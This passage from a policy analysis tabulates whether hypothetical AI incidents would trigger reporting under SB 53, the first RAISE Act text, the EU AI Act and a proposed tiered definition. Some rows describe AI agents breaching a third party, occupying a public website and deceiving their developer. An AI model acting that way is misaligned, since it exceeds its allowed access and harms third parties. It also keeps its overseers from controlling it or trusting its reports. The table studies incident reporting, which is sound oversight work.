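The table covers both reporting duties under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta note that, according to non-binding guidance from the Commission, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. This makes two of the European verdicts less certain than the Act's wording would suggest. The verdicts on the first RAISE Act refer to the original text, which New York replaced before it took effect.

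| Event | SB 53 | First RAISE text | AI Act | Tiered definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody injured | No | Probably yes, but doubtful: theft is listed, but must show increased risk of critical harm | Probably not, but doubtful: no listed harm, though the guidance counts cybersecurity breaches | Yes: urgent notice |
| Agent breaches a third party, nobody injured | Probably not, but doubtful: depends on the deception limb | Probably yes, but doubtful: unrequested behavior, but the evidence of increased risk is open to dispute | Doubtful: depends on the harm, the guidance and whether the model is on the market | Yes: urgent notice |
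| Agents occupy a public website | Probably not, but doubtful: agents may deceive their developer without materially increasing catastrophic risk | Doubtful: unrequested behavior, but weak evidence of increased risk | Probably not, but doubtful: depends on whether the damage to property is serious | Summary for one small site; threshold report if grouping brings in more than ten sites and the company took over a week to notice |
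| Chatbot linked to one death | Probably not, but doubtful: "loss of control" is undefined | No, unless the case also shows increased risk of critical harm | Probably yes, but doubtful: one death is enough, but the link to the model may be hard to establish | Yes: urgent notice, without proof of cause |
| Biased loan refusals | No | No | Probably yes from December 2027 if the bias is large-scale; doubtful for a few applicants | Threshold report if over 1,000 people are affected and the bias lasted over a week unnoticed; doubtful, because the law would have to cover credit systems and somebody would have to detect the bias |
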